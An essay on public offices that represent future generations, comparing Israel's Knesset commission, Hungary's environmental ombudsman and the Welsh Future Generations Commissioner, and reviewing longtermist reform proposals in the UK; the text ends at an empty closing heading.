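# Guardians for Future Generations as a Policy Against Existential Risk

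## The idea and the first offices, in Israel and Hungary

A guardian for future generations is a public office with a formal mandate to represent the interests of people not yet born. The holder may be called a commissioner, ombudsman or envoy. Today's decisions about pensions, coastlines or groundwater will affect the lives of unborn people, who cannot vote, lobby or sue. A guardian is meant to do some of these things for them, roughly as a legal guardian acts for a small child. Malta proposed such a post at the United Nations in 1992, during preparations for the Rio Earth Summit, but the first working offices were national ones, in Israel and then in Hungary.

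The usual argument for these offices starts from political short-termism, the tendency of governments to favour near-term results over larger effects that arrive after the next election. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill estimate that most elected officials look two to five years ahead, partly because distant effects are uncertain and partly because voters reward benefits they can see before polling day. Both philosophers advocate longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may be yet to come. Their concern overlaps with the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A government that reduces such a risk pays now, but most of the people who benefit live in other countries or have not been born.

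Some other bodies consider the long term but are not guardians. A parliamentary committee, such as Finland's Committee for the Future, consists of sitting politicians, who answer to present voters. A foresight unit, such as the Centre for Strategic Futures in the Singapore prime minister's office, studies trends and risks for the government but has no duty to represent anyone. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who deliberate and give the government non-binding advice.

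### Israel's Commission for Future Generations

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001 by amending the law on parliamentary procedure. Yosef Lapid, leader of the secular-liberal party Shinui, had proposed a separate corporation with authority over both government and parliament, which ministers would have had to consult before issuing relevant regulations. The coalition agreed only to a unit inside parliament. This history comes from *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that draws on Hebrew sources and an interview with Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, the commission's former deputy head. The Speaker of the Knesset appointed Shlomo Shoham, a judge and former legal adviser to the parliament's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee, for a five-year term.

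The Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) described its procedure in a guide that dates from its working years and includes an English translation of the law. Review of a bill went as follows:

1. The parliament's secretariat sent the commissioner every bill. Committees sent him the regulations that came to them for approval, except those that were confidential by law.
2. He picked out the ones with "particular relevance for future generations". For bills, he notified the Speaker, who told the chairs of the committees responsible.
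3. Each chair had to invite him to the debate and agree its timing with him, leaving "reasonable time" for him to collect data and write an opinion.
4. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament with the bill, in the explanatory notes if he wrote before the first reading and in an appendix if he wrote later.

A committee could also agree on changes with the commissioner in advance, in which case he did not need to file an opinion. This gave both sides a reason to negotiate early.

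He could demand any document or report he needed from the bodies that Israel's State Comptroller inspects, including ministries, local authorities and state enterprises. A minister could withhold material that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over the rest.

The law listed twelve subjects, from natural resources and education to demography and technology, and the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add more. The list left out defence and foreign affairs. This is a large gap for existential risk, because those subjects cover most of what a government decides about war, including nuclear war. The explanatory notes to the bill did mention genetic engineering and the consequences of new technology. According to *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), which first appeared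 in 2018 and studied six institutions, no other body in the sample came closer to mentioning existential risk.

Rachlevsky told Kopča that the commission got the first section of Israel's Coastline Act to describe the coast as the property of the public and of future generations. The guide confirms that Shoham had taken up a bill on developing and preserving the Mediterranean shore. The change was one of principle, however, and Rachlevsky named no building that the wording had stopped. Kopča also repeats a count of 93 successful bills that the commission initiated in five years, compared with two or three for the average legislator. That count is hard to interpret because the guide says the commission could initiate bills, but the translated law gives it no such power. The count probably includes bills that members of parliament sponsored with the commission's help.

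Shoham's office became famous for its power to delay legislation, which rested on the words "reasonable time". If a committee has to finish a bill by a fixed date and the commissioner needs longer to prepare his opinion, the chair must miss the date, override him or offer him something. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, reports that Shoham claimed his right to give an informed opinion even when the law required the Knesset to decide within a set time, and describes the effect as an informal veto. Jones and colleagues go further and list "veto legislation" among the commission's powers.

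Israel's commissioner had considerable leverage in the legislature but no veto. Nothing in the translated law let him strike down a bill or force a second vote, and parliament could ignore his opinion once he had given it. In a passage quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham wrote that he rarely used the power to delay, and then only informally and behind the scenes, because it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides".

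His term ended in 2006, and the Speaker did not appoint a successor. Rachlevsky regards this as a breach of the law, and a petition to the Supreme Court did not produce an appointment. Three earlier bills to abolish the commission had stood little chance, but a fourth succeeded in 2007, when the office had been without a head for months. The bill's sponsor argued that every law should take care of future generations anyway, so a special institution wasted taxpayers' money.

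The official reason for ending the commission was cost. According to a paper from the Knesset's research centre, members also felt the commission had received "too much authority to interfere in their work", and one objected to an outside party "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Rachlevsky calls the budget argument an excuse. She thinks politicians saw the commission as a threat, disliked the press attention Shoham attracted and questioned an unelected official's right to speak for the future. She also suspects that business groups played a part, since they had reason to fear the commission's environmental work. She says someone has proposed reviving the commission in every parliamentary term since, without success.

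### Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner

Rachlevsky also recalls that the Israeli commission helped to set up its Hungarian counterpart. The Hungarian office had quite different origins, however, in a campaign that the civic group Védegylet launched in 2000 with a draft bill by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. While the parties showed little interest, the campaigners ran a shadow ombudsman, which took up environmental cases and published annual reports. Two attempts to bring the bill to parliament failed. By 2007 Sólyom was President of the Republic, and parliament then voted almost unanimously to create the post. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, consider his support indispensable to that vote.

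Parliament elected the commissioner for six years on the president's nomination. Candidates had to be outstanding scholars of environmental and nature protection law or have at least ten years of practice in it, and they could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. Sándor Fülöp won the necessary two-thirds majority in May 2008.

The commissioner's job was narrower than his title suggested. Hungary's constitution at the time protected everyone's right to a healthy environment but did not mention future generations, and the law required the commissioner to protect that right. Fülöp's office commented on draft laws, did research and, above all, handled complaints. Johnson and Asquith, who interviewed him in 2010 for the magazine *Solutions*, reported 600 complaints and 30 legislative drafts in 14 months. In a typical case, his staff visited the site, talked to residents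 and officials, and sent a draft finding to everyone concerned before settling their legal opinion.

The sources disagree about how much force such an opinion had. Jones and colleagues describe a commissioner who could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, with police and other enforcement bodies to back him up. Fülöp's own description is more modest: "we lack executive branch-type powers". His two largest cases fit his version better, because in both he had to persuade someone else to act.

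One concerned a military radar station that the Ministry of Defence planned to build above Pécs, a city of about 160,000 people. The site lay in the protective zone of a drinking-water reservoir, and residents might be exposed to radiation whose long-term effects Fülöp considered unknown. The city and a campaign group sued the ministry. At their request, Fülöp joined as a friend of the court, who submits arguments without being a party to the case, and his office wrote four long letters in support. After two years the Supreme Court cancelled the building permit. The win was on a defence project, and Israel's law had left defence off its list of fields. The outcome doesn't show how much the letters contributed.

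In the other case Fülöp sued in his own right and lost. He opposed a 50-megawatt straw-fired power plant at Szerencs, near the Tokaj vineyards. The plant would have needed 200 round trips by large trucks every day. The case went on to the Supreme Court, and meanwhile the investor's backers seemed to have abandoned the plant because of the local conflict. The office could investigate, publish and litigate, and its attention could make a project unattractive, but it had no veto over legislation.

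### From commissioner to deputy

Fülöp's independent office lasted less than four years. Fidesz, the right-wing party that had come to power in 2010, wrote a new constitution, and on 1 January 2012 Hungary replaced its four parliamentary commissioners with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and two deputies, one for minorities and one for future generations. Jones and colleagues report large budget cuts and vastly reduced powers. They think Fülöp's interventions against private and government interests probably created pressure to weaken him, but they cite no statement or document that shows this.

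The simpler explanation is that the green ombudsman's office was demoted as part of a general merger. The commissioner for minorities, who had not blocked a radar station, was made a deputy in the same way. The government may still have had a motive against the green ombudsman in particular, but the demotion alone is poor evidence of one.

Although the office shrank, its mandate became broader on paper. The new constitution charges the deputy with protecting "the interests of future generations", which could cover state debt or health care as well as the environment. Debisso and Szabó argue that the new structure has considerable advantages, though Szabó is not a neutral judge because he held the deputy's post himself. The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the deputy can go to the Constitutional Court only through the Commissioner.

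The deputy's inability to bring a case alone has mattered. Gyula Bándi, the present deputy, wrote in 2026 that he had twice asked the Commissioner to challenge laws that turned anti-environmental emergency decrees into permanent legislation, "up till now without any success". The deputy can still inform a case, however. Bándi's note, in *Recent development/climate litigation*, includes extracts from a 2025 ruling in which the Constitutional Court annulled Hungary's target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Hungary had already met the target by 2023, so the target required nothing further of the present generation. The judges drew on findings from Bándi's office, a ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the national parks.

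Parliament re-elected Bándi with 163 votes in December 2022, according to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022). His six-year term should run until late 2028, but the post may change before then. Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to the Tisza party, whose two-thirds majority is large enough to rewrite the constitution, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) points out. The Polish research institute IES (2026) reported in July that the government planned to open debate on a new constitution in September and finish with a referendum. The new majority had already cut short the president's term, so a fixed term offers limited protection. Bándi noted plans for a Ministry of the Living Environment and thought environmental issues might now get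 better treatment.

### Did strong powers shorten the offices' lives?

Jones and colleagues draw the lesson from these two histories that politicians tend to reject institutions that receive too much power too early. A blunter version is that strong guardians do not survive a change of government. Two cases are too few to establish either claim, and these two do not match very well.

The Israeli case partly supports the point about power. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's authority, but they also complained about its cost, and their objection to an outsider making moral judgments would apply equally to an office that only gave advice. Nobody quoted above, including Rachlevsky, gives a change of government as the reason. The commission was also easy to abolish, because the Speaker could leave the post empty and a simple repeal could then end it. A much weaker office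 with the same appointment rules would have been just as easy to abolish.

In Hungary, the new government did come first, but the merger would presumably have absorbed an environmental ombudsman with weaker powers too. To show that Fülöp lost his independence because of his powers, one would want evidence that his office lost more than the minorities commissioner's did, and Jones and colleagues don't make that comparison.

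Bodies with little power have also been abolished. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission analysed and criticised policy but could not block it, and the government abolished it in 2010. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, a research body, in 1995. Finland's committee, which has almost no formal power over legislation, has lasted since 1993, and Jones and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-party support at its creation. But such support did not save Hungary's ombudsman, which began with a nearly unanimous vote.

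A power to delay or to sue seems to give politicians a motive to get rid of a guardian, but the evidence does not show that weaker powers protect one from abolition. Wales chose the weaker design in its 2015 legislation, which created a commissioner who can advise public bodies but cannot compel them.

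## Wales since 2015: a commissioner who advises but cannot compel

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 relies less on its guardian than the Israeli and Hungarian laws did, because it also places duties on public bodies. It now covers 56 bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils, health boards and fire services. Each must set its own well-being objectives, take steps to meet them, and contribute as much as it can to seven national goals. The goals are a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. None of them mentions catastrophic or existential risk.

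The bodies must also follow the sustainable development principle, which means meeting present needs without compromising those of future generations. In practice they have to take account of five "ways of working":

- **Long-term:** balance short-term needs against the need to safeguard long-term ones.
- **Prevention:** act to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- **Integration:** consider how their objectives affect the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies.
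- **Collaboration:** work with anyone who could help to meet the objectives.
- **Involvement:** bring in people with an interest in the goals, and make sure they reflect the diversity of the area.

These duties concern how a body decides but leave the decision to the body. A council that has weighed the long-term effects and consulted its residents can still approve a project that later generations will regret. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University thinks a court could review whether a body had taken account of the five ways of working, but she notes that such procedural duties sometimes give judges limited scope. Her evidence appears in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), which is the fullest account so far of how the Act has worked.

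Two officials monitor the public bodies. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether the bodies apply the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps to meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner advises the bodies, promotes the principle, does research and publishes a progress report a year before each Senedd election. Sophie Howe was the first commissioner, and Derek Walker, appointed in 2022, succeeded her.

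Marie Brousseau-Navarro, Walker's deputy, sorts Wales's commissioners into three types. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, protect the rights of a particular group. Promoters, such as the Future Generations Commissioner, encourage and advise. Walker calls this the weakest type. He cannot delay a bill, as Shoham did in Israel, or bring a case against a damaging project, as Fülöp did in Hungary.

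### Section 20 reviews

The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review, a formal investigation into how well a public body is safeguarding the interests of future generations. The body has to take part, provide evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but it does not have to carry them out. "It's not a strong power", Walker, the commissioner, told the committee.

A body can therefore meet its obligation by replying, even if it changes nothing. If it does not cooperate at all, the commissioner cannot penalise it. Howe asked the committee for changes to the Act that would add a formal way to follow up a review and a right to apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with a review's requirements. Without these powers, a commissioner can only publicise the failure and hope that embarrassment leads the body to act.

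Howe carried out both reviews that the office had completed by March 2026. One examined the Welsh Government's implementation of the Act. It started from the view that the Act is a programme of cultural change, which will fail unless public bodies change their internal processes and how their staff work. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review 2022*, the commissioner's page on the review, offers the final report, a "maturity matrix" and a progress checker for the five ways of working.

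It is hard to say what the two reviews achieved. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that section 20 reviews were rare and expensive and that it was unclear whether they had led to any change. The committee concluded that commissioners had used the power effectively, but gave no example of a change resulting from a review. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. This is plausible but almost impossible for outsiders to check, because there is no report when a private threat succeeds.

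Funding also limits the commissioner's power to conduct reviews, because ministers control the budget for reviews that may concern their own conduct. Howe depended on them to fund her reviews. The office used to save reserves for years in which it planned a review, but Walker says a change in accounting rules has ended this.

Walker nevertheless opened his first review in July 2026. The review, called Project Ynni after the Welsh word for energy, covers how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). Walker wants a faster move to renewable energy and a larger share of the benefits for local communities. The office spent July and August collecting views and planned to decide the review's formal focus in October.

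Wales is likely to miss its government's target for renewables to match 100% of the country's electricity consumption by 2035. In Future Generations Wales' *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026), sent in February, Walker cited an estimate by the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales that capacity would have to quadruple by then. The Institute of Welsh Affairs helped him prepare the advice in the letter.

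Project Ynni may prove useful. But the commissioner's office is using it to ask the government to move faster towards a target the government set itself, so even a good result would reveal little about whether the office can change the minds of ministers who disagree with it.

### The M4 relief road

The M4 relief road is a better test because the commissioner opposed something the government wanted to build. The existing M4 passes Newport through the Brynglas Tunnels, which opened in 1967 and were designed for 30,000 vehicles a day but now carry more than 75,000. The government preferred the Black Route, a 14-mile, six-lane motorway south of the city that would have crossed the Gwent Levels wetlands.

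Howe submitted written evidence against the £1.1 billion M4 road scheme to the public inquiry. In Future Generations Wales' *Commissioner challenges 1bn M4 road*, she argued that there was no explanation of how the scheme would meet the needs of the future generations who would have to pay for it. She also argued that the idea was 25 years old, mainly addressed current congestion, and took no account of rapid growth in rail travel or of driverless vehicles that might ease the traffic.

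Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reports that the government rejected the commissioner's suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act, calling it "wholly unwarranted" in its closing submission. The government, which had created both the Act and her post, now disagreed with her about what the Act meant, and nothing in the law made her reading binding.

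The inquiry heard evidence for and against the road over 83 sitting days. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled the scheme, citing its cost, which had reached an estimated £1.6 billion, and the damage to the environment (Peters, *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’*). Howe welcomed the "brave decision" (Senedd Research, *Black route blocked*, 2019).

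It is unclear how much Howe influenced the cancellation, if at all. Both of Drakeford's reasons overlap with her case, and her evidence may have made it easier for a Labour First Minister to drop a road that a Labour government had promoted. But she was one objector among many, and a government with no commissioner could also have rejected the road because of its price or to protect the Gwent Levels.

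It did not settle the matter either. In May 2026 Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took over the government under Rhun ap Iorwerth, who opposed the Black Route but wanted a "roads-based" solution. In June his deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, told the Senedd that the Black Route was not a credible option. Protecting the Gwent Levels was one of the main reasons, according to Nation.Cymru's *Gridlock fears after minister takes M4 relief road ‘off the table’*. Hooper also said another external review was not the answer.

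On 6 October he announced an 18-month study of road options. *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) quotes BBC reporting that the study could include wider tunnels or even a different new motorway south of Newport. Shorter-term plans include better rail stations and bus links, and possibly the closure of some motorway junctions. Ames also points out that the review ministers relied on excluded tolls and road charging because the government was not pursuing them. Those measures would reduce traffic, so a body that took prevention seriously would presumably want to consider them.

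Walker had urged ministers that morning not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*), but he has no power to delay the study or block what it recommends. Political pressure has meanwhile shifted towards building a relief road. Labour, which cancelled the road, now wants one (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). In November, Newport councillors also demanded one, calling the junction closures "reckless" (Thomas, 2026, *Councillors demand relief road instead of junction closure 'carnage'*).

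### Ten years of evidence

*No Time to Lose*, an April 2025 report by the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, gives broader evidence than one road of whether the Act has changed how Wales is run. It draws lessons from his office's work under the Act. Crompton found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term plans and affecting some day-to-day decisions. But he also found bodies that had given it "little or no explicit consideration", and said the health system in particular had some way to go. He concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", a judgment also reported in the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

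Crompton has acknowledged that his audits are limited because the law makes them concentrate on how public bodies set objectives. He would like to look more broadly at how they carry out the Act. His finding is good evidence that many bodies have not made the Act part of how they work, but weaker evidence about what happened in those that have.

Walker published his own five-yearly report on the same day. He praised Wales's recycling rate and its investment in sustainable transport, but told the BBC he was "frustrated at progress". He warned that Wales was off target on health, climate and nature. The report contains 50 recommendations.

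The Senedd committee took evidence from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, held five hearings and consulted nearly 350 members of the public. Most of the written evidence came from organisations that the Act covers or that work on the problems it addresses, so the inquiry carefully collected informed opinion rather than measuring the Act's effects.

The committee found pockets of good practice, slow progress overall and low public awareness. It thought the most pressing problem was the failure to build prevention into decisions. Witnesses said that annual budgets pushed public bodies to cope with short-term pressures by cutting services with long-term benefits, a habit the Act was meant to break. Public involvement was weak too. One member of the public complained that the council listened to residents about minor things, "like picking benches for a park", but ignored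 them on anything contentious. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University reported research in which public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involve people.

The office is very small for its job. Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee that the office receives about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. Witnesses generally thought the commissioner was good value, but the Auditor General has not assessed the Act's value for money and said that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible.

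The office's own figures are better evidence of its reach than of its results. Walker sent the committee a survey in which nearly 80% of stakeholders rated their understanding of the Act as fairly good or better, while about one in five had basic awareness or none, but stakeholders are the people most likely to know about it. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks earlier generations for clean air, the kind of outcome the office wants but nobody can measure yet.

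### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Howe, the Institute of Welsh Affairs and several others told the committee that it is difficult to show that a public body took a decision because of the Act. Most of the bodies came under the Act at the same time, which leaves few similar Welsh bodies to compare them with. Eight more joined in 2024 and might serve as a small, late-starting comparison group. English councils are outside the Act, but they have a different government and different budgets. The decade also included Brexit, the pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living, all of which diverted attention from long-term plans.

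The available records do not help much. Each body chooses its own objectives, some for less than five years and some for more than a decade, and none has to use the national indicators to track its progress. Walker says this makes it impossible to assess progress towards the objectives. Peter Davies, a former Sustainable Development Commissioner, told the committee that some bodies still comply through a separate process that has little to do with their operational planning. A researcher who counted references to the Act in the bodies' paperwork would therefore overestimate its influence.

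The Welsh Government started planning an evaluation but had not committed to one by the election in May 2026. In 2025 it brought in a research fellow, Adrian Kay, to design a study that would probably last several years. By December Kay had scoped an approach, and officials were working out options and costs. Walker said he would have expected to be much more closely involved. Ministers put off a decision until after the election because they could not bind their successors.

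### Persuasion or sanctions

Many of the witnesses complained that the Act "lacks teeth". The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, said the Act contains no obvious tool for testing whether a decision advances the goals and specifies no consequences if it doesn't. Environmental groups added that nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. For example, attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets failed. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental charities, accepts that advice was the right approach while public bodies were learning their new duties, but thinks that period is over.

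Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, sees it as a constitutional framework and opposes including penalties in it. Howe and Crompton also told the committee that they preferred encouraging a change of culture to strengthening enforcement. They reason that officials who fear a sanction will protect themselves from it, which may lead them to produce better documents rather than better decisions. Several public bodies, including the environmental regulator Natural Resources Wales, agreed and warned that strict enforcement could damage cooperation. These bodies have an interest in opposing sanctions, since they would be the ones sanctioned.

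The worry about box-ticking is reasonable, but Wales already has that problem without sanctions. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, told the committee that implementation often amounts to "tick-box exercises or greenwashing". The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Howe wants the courts as a last resort when a body defies a review, and Davidson wants commissioners to use section 20 more often. Walker defends a law that works through shared responsibility, but the committee cites his written evidence among its sources for a proposed power to issue directives.

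Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, raised Israel's commission as a warning about guardians with too much power. The Israeli and Hungarian histories suggest that this lesson is weaker than it sounds, and Wales does not yet provide much evidence for the opposite lesson either. Its commissioner has lasted longer than either of the earlier offices did in their original form, but the office had never faced a change of governing party before May 2026, because Labour had led the Welsh Government since the Act passed.

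### The committee's proposals

The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and proposed a compromise. It thought much stronger enforcement might damage the relationship between the commissioner and public bodies, but that a lack of accountability was reducing public trust. It therefore asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. The committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, called for "real teeth" in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026).

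Such a power could matter a lot in a case like the M4. Howe could have asked a court whether the government had properly applied the Act, instead of having to rely on the government's own opinion. But because most of the duties are procedural, winning might only oblige ministers to make the same decision again with better reasons.

The committee's other main proposal was to make the office more independent. It called the restrictions on funding for section 20 reviews "unacceptable" and wanted a quick change to let the office carry over reserves. In the longer term, it suggested that the Senedd rather than ministers should appoint and fund the commissioner, with the law in place by early 2029 so that it covers the next commissioner. The office would then no longer depend on the government of the day, but it could still be neglected. Israel's commission belonged to parliament, and the Speaker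 left the post empty.

Jane Hutt, the minister responsible in the outgoing Labour government, told the committee in December 2025 that she saw no need for further change in enforcement, although she was open to adjusting how the office pays for reviews. She described the absence of legally enforceable rights against public bodies as an "intentional policy choice". That choice now belongs to the Plaid Cymru-led government. The committee asked it for a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 Senedd election.

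## How existential-risk researchers took up the idea, and the objections

The Hungarian and Welsh offices grew mainly out of concern for the environment. In their 2018 study, Jones and colleagues asked whether similar institutions could help to prevent catastrophes from new technology, such as synthetic biology or artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars had discussed how to represent future generations on climate change and resource depletion, they noted, but had hardly considered technological risks. They made seven recommendations for the UK:

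- MPs and peers should form an all-party parliamentary group on future generations.
- The explanatory notes to every government bill should describe its long-term risks.
- Institutes that study the future and catastrophic risk should set up an expert panel to advise the government.
- If Britain ever passes a Bill of Rights, it should include intergenerational rights.
- In the longer term, parliament should create a joint committee of MPs and peers to check every government bill against the interests of future generations.
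- Any new institution should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability.
- Civil society groups should build cross-party support for all this.

None of these is a guardian. Jones and colleagues also rejected a much stronger idea, Rupert Read's plan for a third house of parliament whose members, chosen by lot, could veto new laws and force reviews of old ones. They objected that institutions with veto powers had not lasted long. The Israeli and Hungarian offices are weak evidence for this, since neither had a veto. The study also wrongly describes the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding.

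Jones and colleagues admitted that their own proposals were weak. They thought the institutions politicians would tolerate were not powerful enough to protect future generations, but proposed feasible ones anyway because "a small step forward is better than no step at all".

### The parliamentary group

The first recommendation was carried out before the study appeared in a journal. Cambridge students created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, and the study's authors were among those involved. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no formal powers, and charities or companies often pay for their staff. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supported the group and hoped it would lead to better discussion of "future generations, and hence existential risk".

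The group hired staff in 2019. According to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), it cost £63,500 to run for the 13 months to June 2021, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the money. Over those 13 months, the group held 13 events and grew from 80 to 108 members.

Brian and Hilton, who both worked for the group, claimed two policy successes in the period. The Scottish National Party promised a law that would make public bodies consider the long-term consequences of their decisions, and the UK government promised to review how it assesses national risks. They estimated that a major policy success cost about £35,000. The evidence for the second is fairly good, because the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the government's 2021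 review of security and foreign policy, but they thought there was a one-in-three chance that the change would have happened without them.

In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), later cut the group's estimated share of the credit for the Scottish promise from 95% to 45%, and for the work on risk from 85% to 50%. Scotland still had no commissioner, and respondents to a 2023 government consultation disagreed about whether it needed one. The UK's risk assessment had improved and now looked five years ahead instead of two for some risks, but the public version still left out supervolcanoes and AI. The promises obtained for the original figure of £35,000 had therefore led to rather modest changes.

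By 2024 the group depended on one person, Caroline Baylon, who had to stop work because of a family emergency, and in March it lost its registration. It registered again in November 2025 and resumed its events. A month later it had still not published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former ministers and heads of the civil service. Hilton now thinks that work on specific risks might have achieved more than trying to improve government in general.

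### Lord Bird's Bill

The group also campaigned for the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a UK version of the Welsh Act. Its sponsor was the group's co-chair, Lord Bird, a crossbench peer and co-founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*.

The Bill centred on impact assessments. The 2020 version, which John and MacAskill quote, would have required public bodies proposing a change in spending or policy to publish a "future generations impact assessment" or explain why they did not need one. In the assessment, they would have had to cover effects on people at least 25 years ahead and state how they would reduce any harm. The Bill would also have created a future generations commissioner for the UK and a joint parliamentary committee, and required certain companies to report how their activities affected national well-being goals.

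The proposed Wellbeing of Future Generations Act came closer to addressing existential risk than the Welsh Act does. In May 2021 the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse told the Commons that it would make governments publish a national risk assessment after every general election, looking 25 years ahead. She mentioned nuclear proliferation, future pandemics and risks from future technologies. Brian and Hilton report that the group's staff drafted some of her words, so the speech is probably a good guide to what the campaign wanted.

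The government said in March 2020 that it could not support the Bill "as it stands". The campaigners then redrafted it to appeal to the large Conservative majority. Bird came first in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority in the Lords, and only three peers spoke against his Bill in the debate. It reached committee stage by October 2021 but never became law. Private members' bills usually don't, and they are mostly used for campaigning. Brian and Hilton suggested that the group spend less effort on the full Bill and more on smaller changes in the same direction.

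### John and MacAskill's four reforms

John and MacAskill start from the causes of political short-termism, which they sort into three kinds.

**Epistemic causes** concern what politicians know. Giving less weight to uncertain distant benefits can be rational, but politicians also make mistakes, such as responding more to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, or assuming the future will resemble the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that some governments may have treated the new coronavirus as another SARS instead of judging the danger by its own infectiousness and fatality rate.

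**Motivational causes** concern what politicians want. Politicians are impatient, like everyone else, and they favour themselves, their families and their communities, who are all alive now.

**Institutional causes** would remain even if politicians were well informed and cared about the future. They include elections, budgets that cover only a few years, and media pressure to respond instantly. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so voters have reason to doubt that a tax raised today for a benefit in 30 years will pay for it.

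Because the causes differ, John and MacAskill propose several remedies. One is a set of research institutes inside government that report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. The institutes would choose their own subjects, and professional associations rather than politicians might select the researchers. Parliament might be required to read their reports and respond. The main precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful.

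They also want a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, to advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years, earn a salary similar to a national legislator's, and have the power to summon experts. Since they would never face an election, they would have no campaign donors to please. Governments sometimes act on such advice. In Ireland, the Citizens' Assembly's advice led to a referendum on abortion and shaped the country's climate plan.

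Their third reform is the posterity impact assessment, a required published estimate of how a proposed law or policy would affect future generations. It would apply to any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Harm in 200 years would count as much as the same harm today if there was reason to think the bill made it more likely. The penalty for a harmful bill could be "soft", such as embarrassment when the opposition reads the assessment, or "hard", such as an insurance premium that legislators pay to cover the expected damage.

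The most radical reform is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Both houses would have to approve bills. Members of the upper house would again come from a lottery, with some seats reserved for experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. The house's later members might set those pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them in turn.

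John and MacAskill think governments could introduce the three advisory reforms immediately, but would leave the upper house for the coming decades and centuries. They give two reasons: modest reforms are easier to pass, and a new government is less likely to repeal them. They support the second reason with the cases of Israel and Hungary, relying on the study by Jones and colleagues, so it has the same weakness. Their best example, the Office of Technology Assessment, was closed, which also counts against the second reason.

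A commissioner is not among the four reforms. John and MacAskill mention guardians only as a warning about starting with too much power.

### Support for guardians

Other longtermists are more supportive of guardians, but not very specific. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recommends investigating ways to represent future generations in national and international institutions. He also recommends that each major power appoint a senior official to deal with foreseeable existential risks, but that job differs from a guardian's.

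The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, comes closest to an endorsement. Founders Pledge names commissioners and parliamentary committees as ways to include future generations in politics, which it says "could be particularly important". It reasons that politicians find it easier to care about people than about an abstraction such as the long-term future. But Founders Pledge is unsure how much short-termism harms the long-term future or which reforms would help. It also worries that if one party adopted the cause, the other might turn against it. For now, it would put more money into research and building credibility than into new institutions.

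### Can anyone speak for the unborn?

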